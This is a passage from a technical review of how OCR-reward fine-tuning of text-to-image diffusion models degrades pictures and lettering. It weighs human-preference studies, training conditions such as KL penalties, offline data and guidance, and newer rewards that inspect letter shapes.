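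Hu and colleagues take the vote as a sign that better recognition scores don't necessarily make text look better to people. That may well be true, but the vote is a weak test of it because several of the recognition scores hadn't improved.

The voting format may also help explain why the two columns are so similar. The percentages in each column add up to 100, so voters apparently could not declare a tie. When all four pictures spelled everything correctly, a voter still had to name one as the most accurate, and probably chose the one that looked best. With a generator this good at spelling, that must have happened often, so the "text accuracy" column may partly reflect how the pictures looked. In the FLUX.1 vote, where people could declare a tie, they did so more than four times out of five.

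Of all the questions in these four studies, the aesthetics question focuses most closely on the lettering itself, but it combines letter shape with typeface, size, colour and how naturally the words fit the scene. A vote against a picture could therefore reflect dislike of an oversized caption or of a broken stroke.

Fine-tuning on a text reward doesn't always lose a model votes. The winner of this vote was also a fine-tuned Qwen-Image. In *TextAlign*, a vision-language model checked for misshapen letters as well as wrong ones, and people gave the trained models more votes than their base models for both text fidelity and how well the text fitted the picture.

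### Votes between trained models

The other two teams compared OCR-trained models with their own alternatives and published no vote against the untrained generator on this task.

Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with their own method, DDRL, and with two existing methods, and chose versions with similar OCR scores. They then counted how often people preferred each existing method to DDRL. The vote difference in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the existing method won minus the percentage that DDRL won.

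| Training method | OCR score | Vote difference against DDRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 0 |

Assuming there were no ties, DDRL won about 61% of its comparisons with Flow-GRPO and about 77% of those with DanceGRPO. The Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO models had nearly the same OCR score but did very differently with voters, so the score is a poor predictor of which pictures people will like.

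Ye and colleagues describe the voting procedure for their video experiments, and the picture votes presumably followed it. Fifteen people compared pairs of results side by side, in random order and without knowing which method had made which. For each pair, they chose the result they preferred or declared a tie. Half of them had co-written the paper. The team reports about 9,600 comparisons for the videos but gives no count for the pictures.

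The question was about general preference, so each vote could reflect all four judgements at once. Ye and colleagues think DDRL led because it stayed closer to the base model's style and realism, but the voters didn't give reasons.

This table doesn't show that people preferred the untrained Stable Diffusion to the OCR-trained versions, because a model can lose to DDRL and still be better than the model it started from. For example, in one of the team's video experiments, which used a different reward, DanceGRPO trailed DDRL by 10.5 points while the untrained model trailed it by 22.9.

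In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind GDRO, ran a similar test of their correction to Flow-GRPO's update rule. People compared 100 pairs of pictures from the OCR task and a task about composing objects, judging image quality, how well the picture matched the prompt, and overall quality. The team charts the wins, ties and losses and describes a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality. On the project page, they also claim an advantage in matching the prompt, but they leave this out of the paper's summary.

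For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the OCR scores were 0.94 with ordinary Flow-GRPO and 0.93 with the correction. As in the DDRL vote, people clearly preferred one of two models with nearly equal OCR scores. None of the three questions was about spelling or the letters. GRPO-Guard doesn't report how many people took part.

### How far to trust the votes

The panels were small, with 21 people in the FLUX.1 vote and ten in the Qwen-Image vote. The number of prompts matters at least as much as the number of voters. If one of the 20 sets contains an obviously spoiled picture, most of the 21 people will reject it, so their votes on that set provide little more evidence than a few votes would. The 420 votes per question are therefore much weaker evidence than 420 votes on 420 different prompts. Hu and colleagues don't say how many pictures their ten people judged.

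Each team was also testing its own method, which did best in that team's study, though only narrowly on general quality for GDRO. This matters less when comparing the untrained model with the OCR-trained one, since neither was the team's own method. But the teams trained the OCR versions themselves and decided when to stop. Wang and colleagues label their 0.95 version "severely hacked", so its 8.09% shows what people think of a run that went too far. The 0.87 version, which won 17.86%, is a fairer example of moderate training.

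Hiding the names of the methods only partly blinds the voters. An author who knows that the older methods produce large, centred captions can often guess which method made each picture. This is a particular concern with the DDRL votes because the panel included authors.

The percentages are also hard to interpret because people picked one winner out of four. If the other entries didn't affect the odds between any two versions, the untrained Qwen-Image would beat the OCR-trained one in 21.3 / (21.3 + 9.4), or about 69%, of direct comparisons. But that assumption fails when entries resemble each other. If the OCR-trained and TextPecker-trained pictures often looked alike, and the TextPecker one was usually slightly better, the OCR-trained version would win very few votes even if people liked it as much as the untrained model.

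Comparing two pictures at a time avoids this. *DCText* (2025), which proposes a way to improve text without an OCR reward, used this format with the display order shuffled and FLUX among the competitors. With ties excluded, statistical tests showed a clear gain in text accuracy over FLUX (p < 0.0001) but no significant difference in image quality. The question about accuracy still combined spelling, legibility and completeness. Comparing a base model with its OCR-trained copy in the same way would answer this section's question much more directly than any of the four votes does.

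Even so, I think people probably do judge the whole picture to be worse when a model is heavily trained. The untrained FLUX.1 won four times as many quality votes as the 0.95 version, despite its worse spelling, and the DDRL and GRPO-Guard votes also went against models with high OCR scores. The evidence that people find the text itself worse comes from one vote by ten people on one generator.

### No ratings of slant or letter shape

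None of the four teams asked people about the angle of the text or about the shape of the letters on its own. The votes therefore can't show whether OCR training makes letters look misshapen or slanted to people. FLUX.1 could have lost quality votes entirely because of missing scenery, and people might even have liked the straighter, bolder lettering.

The only evidence for those two claims is still the sample pictures and the automated checks. The human votes don't prove that letters are crooked or broken, because the voters weren't asked about that.

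*TIQA* (Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable method for rating letters. About 4,500 people who had passed a short exam rated 10,000 pieces of text cut out of generated pictures. Each piece got at least 50 ratings from 0 to 5, for a total of more than 500,000. Raters were instructed to judge visible flaws and to ignore meaning and spelling as far as possible. A correctly spelled word with broken strokes should therefore score lower than a cleanly drawn misspelling, whereas an OCR reward would usually rank the misspelling lower.

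The team also had people rate 1,500 full pictures from ten recent generators in two tasks. In one, people rated the whole picture. In the other, the team first painted everything except the text white so that the scenery couldn't influence the rating.

Koltsov and colleagues weren't studying OCR rewards, and their ratings don't compare a generator before and after training on one. The white-background version of their ratings would show whether people think the lettering itself got worse, if it were applied to before-and-after pairs of pictures made from the same prompt and starting noise. But it would give a single score for strokes, spacing, alignment and consistency of style, so researchers would have to ask about slant separately to find out whether people mind it.

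## Which training conditions bring the problem on or hold it back?

Training with the same OCR reward can produce a model that fills the picture with giant text or one that leaves most of the scene intact. Training runs differ in length, in how close they keep the model to its starting point, and in where the training pictures come from. Most published comparisons change several of these factors at once.

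### Longer training

Wang and colleagues evaluated Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev after 160 and 400 training steps. To weigh the higher OCR score at 400 steps against the loss of detail, they defined a corrected score:

corrected score = r · (û − 3) + 0.2

Here r is the average OCR score, and û is the mean of UnifiedReward's grades for coherence, style and match with the prompt. The formula subtracts 3 because û mostly falls between 3 and 4, and adds 0.2 only to make the charts easier to draw.

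| Model | Steps | GPU hours | OCR score | û | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1, untrained | 0 | none | 0.584 | 3.426 | 0.449 |
| Flow-GRPO | 160 | 60 | 0.871 | 3.400 | 0.548 |
| Flow-GRPO | 400 | 149 | 0.954 | 3.295 | 0.481 |
| DanceGRPO | 200 | 75 | 0.872 | 3.391 | 0.541 |
| GDRO | 300 | 30 | 0.872 | 3.419 | 0.570 |

(For GDRO, the formula gives 0.565 instead of the published 0.570. The order stays the same.)

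Between steps 160 and 400, the OCR score rose by about 9%. The part of û above 3 fell by about 26%, so the corrected score dropped.

The corrected score ranks the 400-step model above the untrained one, although people gave the untrained model about four times as many votes for quality. This ranking depends on the arbitrary 3 in the formula. Subtracting 3.1 instead would put the untrained model narrowly ahead. Wang and colleagues concede that the score can't measure the degree of reward hacking precisely. It is more useful for following a single run than for deciding whether training was worthwhile.

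Stopping training early clearly limits the damage, but waiting until the corrected score peaks may be too late. The model trained for 160 steps won fewer quality votes than the untrained model despite a much better corrected score, although vote-splitting may have exaggerated the gap in votes.

Ye and colleagues suggest some warning signs of reward hacking, based on their experiments with video. When a fine-tuned model's ordinary training loss had risen by more than 10%, its outputs were mostly hacked. A steep rise in reward or a sharp fall in the reward's standard deviation can also be a warning sign. They don't claim that these signs detect hacking reliably.

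### With and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues tested the KL penalty most directly, by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the OCR reward with and without the penalty.

| Model | OCR score | DeQA | Aesthetic score | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.59 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| Flow-GRPO without the penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
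| Flow-GRPO with the penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 22.44 | 3.42 |

The DeQA model grades distortions, damaged textures and other low-level flaws, and PickScore predicts which pictures people will prefer. Every quality measure fell without the penalty, but stayed close to the untrained model's value or rose slightly with it. The OCR score with the penalty was only 0.01 lower than without it.

With the penalty, the model needed more training steps to reach a similar OCR score. Early stopping, by contrast, protects quality by limiting how much the model learns. The longer run did less damage, which suggests that the number of steps isn't harmful in itself. How far the model moves from its starting point seems to matter more.

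Training without the penalty also did less damage here than on the task of composing objects, where DeQA fell to 2.77. A plausible reason, which Wang and colleagues give in another context, is that correcting text changes much less of a picture than correcting the number, type or position of objects.

Liu and colleagues claim that "very little reward hacking occurred" in their work, though they acknowledge occasional cases on certain prompts. But they computed the four quality scores on DrawBench, a general set of prompts, so the scores measure whether OCR training made pictures worse in general and are little evidence of its effect on lettering on signs. A model could draw enormous capitals on every sign and still make good pictures of other things.

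Later findings suggest that something like this happens. Ye and colleagues closely followed the Flow-GRPO set-up on the same generator and still found large, centred captions, at an OCR score of only 0.845. Wang and colleagues saw giant text in FLUX.1, but their result is weaker evidence against the KL penalty because they don't state how strong it was in their Flow-GRPO runs.

Ye and colleagues' DanceGRPO run, which had no KL penalty, did much worse with voters than their Flow-GRPO run at almost the same OCR score. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' comparison but, unlike theirs, doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the DanceGRPO run also used the same starting noise for every picture from a prompt.

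Taken together, the results suggest that the penalty protects general picture quality better than it protects the size and placement of lettering.

### Why the penalty can fail

Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the half-finished pictures used to compute the penalty. As training changes the current model, the half-finished pictures it produces become unlike any in the base model's training data. The base model's predictions for them are unreliable, so agreeing with those predictions no longer keeps the picture realistic. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large change in the finished picture.

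One experiment used a video generator with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, ten times the value in the same paper's main comparison. The measured KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared later, so a stable KL value doesn't guarantee good output. Because the experiment used video and a different reward, it doesn't show that the same thing happens to lettering.

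The argument also explains noise and strange textures, which the base model would rarely produce, better than it explains signs with large, upright letters, which are probably quite ordinary for it. Even a perfectly computed penalty allows such a style to spread if the OCR reader favours it.

Ye and colleagues' method, data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), replaces the penalty with the ordinary training loss on a fixed set of pictures. The model has to keep predicting those pictures well while it learns from the reward. For the OCR task, the fixed pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before any reward training. Many contained misspelled text, but they had plenty of background detail.

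This changes the direction in which training measures the difference between the two models. The usual penalty is a reverse KL divergence, averaged over what the trained model produces, while DDRL is based on the forward KL divergence, averaged over the fixed pictures. Suppose 90% of the base model's signs are slanted and the trained model has reduced this to 1%. Reducing it further to 0.1% adds only 0.07 to the reverse divergence, because the trained model rarely produces slanted signs. It adds 2.07 to the forward divergence, because slanted signs still make up 90% of the fixed set. Anchoring to data should therefore make it harder for a style to disappear.

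In theory, DDRL and the usual penalty lead to the same ideal distribution if the fixed pictures come from the base model. That distribution still favours whatever the OCR reader scores highly, so DDRL doesn't correct the reader's bias. But the proof that they match relies on a transformation of the reward that the practical algorithm leaves out, and real training stops well before reaching the ideal distribution.

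In the OCR experiment, DDRL had a slightly lower OCR score than the two baselines but won the human votes. Its pictures kept the untrained model's average PickScore of 0.865 (on a different scale from Liu and colleagues' figures), while Flow-GRPO's average fell to 0.855. DDRL also avoided Flow-GRPO's drop in ImageReward. However, the anchor may not explain the whole difference, because Ye and colleagues describe Flow-GRPO as using classifier-free guidance during training and DDRL as not using it.

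### Learning from a fixed stock of pictures

Flow-GRPO generates new pictures throughout training. If bigger text scores higher, the next round contains more of it, and the model can then make the text even bigger. GDRO trains offline on a fixed set of pictures. Before training, Wang and colleagues had FLUX.1 generate 16 pictures for each of the 19,653 training prompts, about 314,000 in total, and scored them once.

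GDRO then takes six pictures from the same prompt and turns their OCR scores into target probabilities, each proportional to exp(r / 0.05). It also computes an implicit reward for each picture x:

s(x) = −β · (‖v − v_θ‖² − ‖v − v_base‖²)

The program adds noise to the picture, which gives a known correct velocity v. The implicit reward is high if the trained model predicts v better than the base model does. Training adjusts the model until the implicit rewards rank the six pictures in the same order as the OCR scores. The higher the constant β, the less the model has to move from the base model to achieve this.

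Under GDRO, the OCR reader's errors still affect training through the scores. Two pictures scoring 1.0 and 0.95 get target probabilities of 73% and 27%, but if the second scores 0.5, the first gets almost all the probability. A legible slanted sign that the reader wrongly scores low therefore still counts as a bad example. But GDRO lacks the cycle in which the model produces ever larger text and then learns from it.

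At an OCR score of 0.87, GDRO's UnifiedReward grades were slightly higher than Flow-GRPO's for coherence (3.74 against 3.73) and style (3.24 against 3.18), and slightly lower for match with the prompt (3.28 against 3.29). The sample pictures and the human votes are stronger evidence for GDRO than these grades.

Offline training didn't prevent failure by itself. The GDRO run whose pictures collapsed into stripes was trained offline, with β lowered from 12 to 6. Training was also unstable with groups of two pictures, but worked with groups of four, six and eight. Wang and colleagues had to add an ordinary training loss on the best picture in each group, because without it the model became less likely to produce even that picture. This loss resembles DDRL's anchor, so GDRO's advantage over Flow-GRPO could come from the fixed pictures, the added loss, the different update rule, or some combination.

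Luo's comparison is more useful because he trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium both ways with several methods. His fixed pictures came from the untrained model. The table gives the OCR score and the ImageReward and DeQA grades, with the two grades measured on DrawBench.

| Method | Fresh pictures: OCR / ImageReward / DeQA | Fixed pictures: OCR / ImageReward / DeQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWM | 0.75 / 0.73 / 3.62 | 0.85 / 0.90 / 3.48 |
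| DiffusionNFT | 0.70 / 0.68 / 3.67 | 0.53 / 0.62 / 3.52 |
| DGPO | 0.76 / −0.45 / 2.56 | 0.87 / 0.99 / 3.33 |
| iTDM, Luo's own method | 0.96 / 0.80 / 3.97 | 0.92 / 0.95 / 3.68 |

Training offline on fixed pictures improved the ImageReward grade for three of the four methods but worsened the DeQA grade for three. It rescued DGPO but left DiffusionNFT worse than no training at all. This inconsistency suggests that offline training isn't a general remedy. The runs also differ in length, so the table doesn't show the exact effect of fixing the pictures.

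### When the reference model moves

Some newer methods, including DiffusionNFT and AWM, compare the current model with a recent copy of itself. The comparison stays informative because the two are similar, but the copy moves along with the model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues show why this can turn a small bias into a large one. If every round reaches its ideal end point and the next round starts from there, the result after K rounds is

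p_K(x | c) ∝ p_base(x | c) · exp(K · r(x, c) / β)

Suppose β is 0.1 and upright text scores 0.05 higher than slanted text. One round multiplies the odds of upright text by 1.65. Ten rounds multiply them by about 148, which would raise upright text from 10% of the pictures to 94%. Ten rounds with this scoring error have the same effect as one round with an error ten times as large. Real training doesn't reach the ideal end point in each round, and updating the copy gradually slows the shift further, but the direction should be the same.

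The experiment fits this account. When the copy followed the current model quickly, the OCR score rose faster, but the distance from the original model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. This collapse did not happen when the copy followed more slowly.

Their method, Centered Reward Distillation (CRD), adds a KL penalty towards the original model, which doesn't move. The penalty is adaptive, with its strength depending on each picture's OCR score:

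penalty weight = r · β_init

With β_init at 0.1, a picture that scores 1.0 gets the full weight of 0.1, one that scores 0.5 gets 0.05, and one with no readable text gets none. This is meant to let the model change freely where the text is wrong and hold it in place where the text is right. But when the OCR reader scores a picture wrongly, the weight is wrong too. If people can read a slanted sign correctly but the OCR reader scores it at 0.5, it gets half the weight of a crude upright sign that scores 1.0.

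In Zhu, Wang and colleagues' tests, a larger initial penalty weight (β_init) gave better-looking pictures but slowed learning. Making the weight adaptive recovered some of the speed with little loss of quality. The adaptive weight is therefore mainly useful for reducing the slowdown caused by a strong penalty.

CRD and Flow-GRPO with its ordinary KL penalty both reached an OCR score of 0.92. On DrawBench, CRD had an ImageReward score of 0.87 and an aesthetic score of 5.33, compared with 0.95 and 5.32 for Flow-GRPO. At equal reward, CRD didn't clearly beat the older method on these measures, and its main advantage is faster training.

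### With and without guidance

With classifier-free guidance, the network predicts one velocity with the prompt and another without it at each step, and the software exaggerates the difference:

v_guided = v_without + s · (v_with − v_without)

A guidance scale of s = 1 means no guidance, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses s = 4.5 by default. Many newer training methods switch guidance off because it requires two predictions per step.

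Luo's runs produced plain backgrounds without guidance and illegible text with it. All of them used the same strength of penalty for departing from the base model.

| Method | With guidance: OCR / ImageReward | Without guidance: OCR / ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.59 / 0.85 | 0.12 / −0.58 |
| AWM | 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.85 / −1.69 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.97 / −1.49 |
| DGPO | 0.76 / −0.45 | 0.97 / −1.70 |
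| iTDM | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.97 / −1.15 |

Without guidance, the untrained model can hardly spell. Training has to raise its OCR score from 0.12 to 0.97, which leaves far more room for the model to drift than starting from 0.59 with guidance. Luo also notes that these methods pull the model towards its own training pictures, which are flawed because they are generated in only a few steps.

The flaw that he blames for the illegible text with guidance lies in subtracting the group's average reward, b. In standard reinforcement learning, this subtraction reduces random variation without changing the average direction of the update. In these methods, that holds only if the network's velocity v_θ matches v_q, the average velocity for the pictures in training. Otherwise the subtraction adds an unwanted push proportional to

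b · (v_θ − v_q)

Guided pictures come from the exaggerated velocity, so there is a mismatch from the start. For a given mismatch, the push also grows as spelling improves, because b rises. Luo's method, Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching (iTDM), trains a small second network to estimate v_q and uses the estimate to remove the push. With guidance on, iTDM reached an OCR score of 0.96 and kept most measures on DrawBench close to the untrained model's, so a high score under this reward evidently doesn't require ruining the picture.

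Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained AWM with guidance and reached an OCR score of 0.96, compared with 0.75 in Luo's runs, and an ImageReward grade of 0.96. They found the pictures over-saturated and stylised but still legible. Guidance during training therefore doesn't always make the text fail, and the outcome seems to depend on the other settings.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues agree with Luo that unguided AWM gets worse scores, but their results differ on how much of this comes from training. Their unguided AWM had an ImageReward score of −0.64 and a PickScore of 20.82, close to the −0.58 and 20.51 of Luo's untrained model, also without guidance. If both teams generated the test pictures in the same way, switching guidance off caused almost all of the apparent damage in Zhu, Wang and colleagues' run. In Luo's runs, training lowered the scores much further. One possible reason for the difference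 is that Zhu's team reports AWM at an early checkpoint, where they considered reward hacking less severe.

Guidance can also distort letters after training has finished. Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that high guidance settings often produced broken glyphs and unstable letter shapes when they generated pictures with their trained model. At a guidance of 3.0, the OCR score fell from 0.92 to 0.87, even though the ImageReward score rose from 0.87 to 1.04. Misshapen letters from an OCR-trained model may therefore come from this setting rather than the reward, so the setting is worth checking first.

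### Adding a reward for variety

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object to the usual KL penalty for a different reason. The penalty compares velocities during generation, whereas developers care about the finished pictures. A model could be penalized for drift even if its velocities changed but its pictures didn't.

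Distributional Functional Rewards (DFR) keeps the velocity penalty but adds a second term to each picture's advantage. One version uses DreamSim, a model of how similar two pictures look to people. It measures variety as the average of 1 − z(x) · z(x′) over pairs of pictures from the same prompt, where z(x) is a picture's list of DreamSim features. A picture's advantage goes up if it looks unlike the rest of its group and down if it looks like them. Other versions compare the trained model's pictures with the base model's, using either the generator's internal representation or a separate image-recognition network.

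When every picture in a group gets full marks from the OCR reader, the OCR reward no longer distinguishes between them, but the variety term still does. The variety term can also offset a slightly lower OCR score for an unusual sign, although a large scoring error would probably outweigh it.

Passaro and colleagues built DFR on RAM, a recent fine-tuning method, and compared it with RAM alone on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At an OCR score of 0.96, the DreamSim version of DFR had 17% more variety than RAM with a tuned KL penalty and took 1% longer to train. Across their OCR and object tasks, DFR gave up to 29% more variety and up to 12% less drift from the base model at matched reward.

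This is a fairly clean comparison, since the added term is the only change to the algorithm. But the DreamSim version is trained to increase variety as DreamSim measures it, so any improvement on that measure partly reflects the training objective. DreamSim also compares whole images, so a higher variety score doesn't necessarily mean more varied lettering. Two signs with identical block capitals can score as different because one hangs in a forest and the other in a station.

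### Which effects have experiments isolated?

The KL penalty's effect on general picture quality is the best-supported, because Liu and colleagues kept the generator, reward and method the same and reached nearly equal OCR scores with and without the penalty. GDRO's tests of β and CRD's tests of the moving copy also changed one setting within a method, and both showed that constraining the model less can lead to collapse. DFR isolates its extra term's effect on variety in much the same way.

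The GDRO results can't separate the effect of longer training from that of a higher OCR score, because later models in a run have both. The run with the KL penalty was slower but did less damage, which suggests that neither is enough to cause the problem without drift.

Most of the evidence on offline training and anchoring to data comes from comparisons that changed more than one thing at once, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. This is true of both GDRO and DDRL, which did better than Flow-GRPO at similar OCR scores. Guidance has a large effect in Luo's experiments, but switching it off also weakens the untrained model. The two teams that tested AWM disagree about what happens with guidance on.

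These experiments measured whole pictures, usually on prompts unrelated to signs. None measured the size, slant or shape of letters while changing a single training condition. The closest evidence for lettering is that the text grew between steps 160 and 400 in Wang and colleagues' samples, which kept the same prompts and starting noise.

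## Does a reward that inspects letter shapes solve it?

Early stopping, KL penalties and fixed sets of pictures don't change how images are scored, so the OCR reader still gives a malformed m the same score as a well-formed one. Several teams have therefore changed the reward to inspect letter shapes. These rewards reduce malformed letters in most published tests, but the improvement over an ordinary OCR reward is often small, and nearly all the new rewards still give a full score to a sign that fills the picture.

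### Scores that still only read

The smallest change keeps PaddleOCR and uses more of its output. *VAR RL Done Right* trains a generator called NextFlow with a reward that has three parts:

reward = completeness + similarity − length penalty

The completeness score averages the reader's confidence over all the requested words, counting zero for any word the reader did not find exactly. For the similarity score, the scorer multiplies each requested word's similarity to its closest match by the reader's confidence. The length penalty is 0.6 times the number of surplus or missing characters, divided by the total length of both texts.

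This closes some gaps in the Flow-GRPO scorer. Word order no longer matters, so a stacked sign that the OCR reader returns as "sale diamond" gets full marks. A window that repeats "diamond sale" loses 0.2 points out of 2, while the older scorer deducted nothing.

The confidence terms lower the score for letters that the reader recognizes with low confidence, some of which will be malformed. But they also lower the score for ornate lettering that people read easily, because the reader's confidence is lower there too. Suppose it reads a correctly spelled sign in gold script with a confidence of 0.6, and a plain sign that says "diamomd sale" with a confidence of 0.95. The script sign scores 1.2 and the misspelled one about 1.3. Under the Flow-GRPO formula, the script sign would have scored higher, 1 to 0.91. Weighting by confidence could therefore strengthen the push towards plain letters.

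Training raised NextFlow's share of correct words on the CVTG-2K benchmark from 0.554 to 0.784. The experiments also changed the training algorithm and included no run with plain edit distance, so they don't show what the confidence terms contributed.

Another approach is to mix the OCR score with scores for general appeal. Zhu and colleagues gave the OCR reward a weight of 0.7, PickScore 0.1 and an aesthetic score 0.2, but published only text scores for the result. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 and also scored letter shape, using their own measure. Training on OCR alone slightly lowered the share of correct words. Adding PickScore and an aesthetic score reversed that drop, raising the share to 0.848. The letter-shape score rose from 0.876 with OCR alone to 0.889, still below the untrained model's 0.899.

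A preference model may give low scores to images with giant text or a blank background. Its score is a weak check on letters, because it is one number for the whole picture and a missing stroke barely changes how the picture looks.

### Marking the malformed letters

TextPecker replaces the OCR reader with a vision-language model that Zhu and colleagues trained to transcribe the text in an image, with a marker in place of each malformed character.

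To get examples of bad lettering, they generated pictures with models ranging from the old Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Qwen-Image. OCR software produced a first transcription, and annotators corrected it and marked the malformed characters. When the letters of a word had run together too badly to count, the annotators used a separate marker for the whole word.

Annotation alone couldn't cover Chinese, which has thousands of characters and many ways to get each one wrong. The team therefore wrote a program that corrupts correct characters by deleting strokes, swapping their positions, or adding strokes from another character. Training the Qwen3-VL version on annotated pictures alone lowered its recall on well-formed Chinese from 0.947 to 0.839, while including the artificial errors raised it to 0.972. The full set has about 1.4 million examples, roughly half of them annotated by people.

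The reward is the average of two scores. For text match, the scorer pairs each requested word with its best counterpart in the picture, adds up the spelling errors, and charges for every word left over on either side. The structural score is

S = 1 − 5 · (malformed characters) / (all characters), but never below 0

The factor of 5 applies only in training. Strong generators malform few letters, so without the factor these errors would hardly change the score. The rewards for the jewelry window compare as follows, assuming the OCR reader reads the malformed letter as the right one and TextPecker marks it as malformed.

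| Picture | OCR reward | Text match | Structural score | TextPecker reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "diamond sale", well drawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "diamomd sale", well drawn | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.96 |
| "diamond sale", one letter malformed | 1 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| words read in reverse order | 0.27 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A malformed letter lowers the reward about seven times as much as a wrong one. The structural score also reaches zero once a fifth of the characters are malformed. If a generator often does worse than that, many of its images get the same structural score, and only the text match distinguishes between them.

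Zhu and colleagues trained each generator using Flow-GRPO, once with the OCR reward and once with the letter-shape reward. The structural and match scores below come from their own test prompts. The last column is the text score from OneIG-Bench, an outside benchmark that uses ordinary text recognition.

| Generator and language | Structural quality, OCR → TextPecker | Text match, OCR → TextPecker | OneIG text score, OCR → TextPecker |
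| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, English | 0.940 → 0.959 | 0.462 → 0.506 | 0.572 → 0.581 |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 0.976 → 0.988 | 0.602 → 0.719 | 0.754 → 0.845 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.989 → 0.992 | 0.827 → 0.837 | 0.986 → 0.990 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.953 → 0.973 | 0.874 → 0.897 | 0.984 → 0.988 |

The share of malformed characters fell from 2.4% to 1.2% for FLUX.1-dev and from 4.7% to 2.7% for Chinese. These reductions are real if the judge is right, though the OCR reward had already removed most of the malformed letters in FLUX.1-dev. The new reward adds little training time, with 100 steps on Stable Diffusion taking 5.52 hours instead of 5.40.

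The team then built the reward up one piece at a time on FLUX.1-dev.

| Reward | Structural quality | Text match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 0.672 | 0.336 |
| PaddleOCR, comparing whole strings | 0.976 | 0.602 |
| PaddleOCR, matching word by word | 0.976 | 0.644 |
| TextPecker as the reader, matching word by word | 0.984 | 0.702 |
| The same, plus the structural score | 0.988 | 0.719 |

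Over a third of the improvement in text match came from matching words individually, which any OCR reward could do. Changing the reader accounted for most of the remaining improvement, because a marked letter counts as a spelling error even without a separate structural score. Adding that score raised structural quality by only 0.004.

### Eight yes-or-no questions

*TextAlign* uses a general vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B by default, instead of training a special judge. The model receives the picture and the requested words and answers eight questions about defects. Two are about the whole picture, namely whether it lacks readable text and whether any characters are badly misshapen. Three are about missing, extra or substituted words, and three are about the same errors in characters. The reward is the share of the eight questions on which the model finds no defect.

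Only the question about misshapen characters concerns the shape of letters. The questions at what the paper calls the glyph level are about spelling. A picture loses an eighth of a point whether one letter is broken or all of them are, as long as they are still recognisable, so reducing twelve broken letters to two does not increase the reward.

The scheme also depends on a general model detecting the damage. Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier, slightly smaller Qwen model and found that it rarely did.

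Training with this reward improved spelling. The F1 score, which penalizes both missed and superfluous words, rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 0.532 to 0.583 for FLUX.1-dev, and from 0.866 to 0.888 for the already accurate Z-Image-Turbo. FLUX.1-dev scored only 0.539 when the reward left out the two questions about the whole picture, but one of them is whether the image contains any text, so the drop can't be attributed to inspecting letter shapes. No run used a plain OCR reward, so it is unknown how the two rewards compare.

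### Blaming the defective word

Flow-GRPO gives every part of a picture the same advantage. Suppose a prompt asks for "diamond sale" on a window and "ends Friday" on a card below it. In one picture, the first text is perfect and the second is garbled, while in another it's the reverse. Both pictures get the same total reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them, even though each has one correct text it could learn from.

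Hu and colleagues address this with a judge and a separate matching program. The judge, TextDART, draws a four-cornered outline around each piece of text, transcribes it and marks malformed characters. It receives the image but not the requested words, so it can't use them to guess what the text should say. The program matches the transcriptions to the request and gives each requested text its own reward, half for spelling and half for letter shape.

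SCANNER is the training method that uses these rewards. It compares each text only with the same text in the other pictures of the group:

A_{i,m} = (r_{i,m} − mean of r_m over the group) / std of r_m over the group

Here r_{i,m} is the reward for text m in picture i. The advantage applies only to the part of the picture that contains that text. In the example, training reinforces the good "ends Friday" and discourages the garbled one, whatever the window above it looks like.

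Early in generation there is no settled place for the text, so SCANNER starts from the score of the whole picture and shifts gradually:

A at position p = w · A_picture + (1 − w) · A_region(p)

The weight w falls from 1 to 0 as the noise declines. The KL penalty is twice as strong in the background as in the text, so the text can change more freely.

The team also tried SCANNER on FLUX.1-dev with the two older readers, which separates the effect of the judge from that of assigning blame by region.

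| Reader and training method | Correct words, CVTG-2K | Structural quality, TextPecker's test set | Letter shape, scored by TextDART |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.503 | 0.661 | 0.464 |
| PaddleOCR, Flow-GRPO | 0.686 | 0.838 | 0.726 |
| TextPecker, Flow-GRPO | 0.772 | 0.836 | 0.809 |
| PaddleOCR, SCANNER | 0.809 | 0.862 | 0.840 |
| TextPecker, SCANNER | 0.807 | 0.840 | 0.897 |
| TextDART, SCANNER | 0.834 | 0.839 | 0.905 |

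The full method clearly beats the ordinary OCR run on correct words and on TextDART's score. But PaddleOCR, which cannot mark a letter as malformed, did better with SCANNER than TextPecker did with Flow-GRPO in all three columns. PaddleOCR with SCANNER also had the highest structural quality of the six. Much of the improvement therefore comes from showing the model where its errors are, and less from inspecting letter shapes.

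Results for English text on Qwen-Image-2512 show the same pattern. With TextDART as the reader and Flow-GRPO as the method, adding the letter-shape score barely changed TextDART's measure, which went from 0.916 with spelling alone to 0.913. Switching to SCANNER raised it to 0.970.

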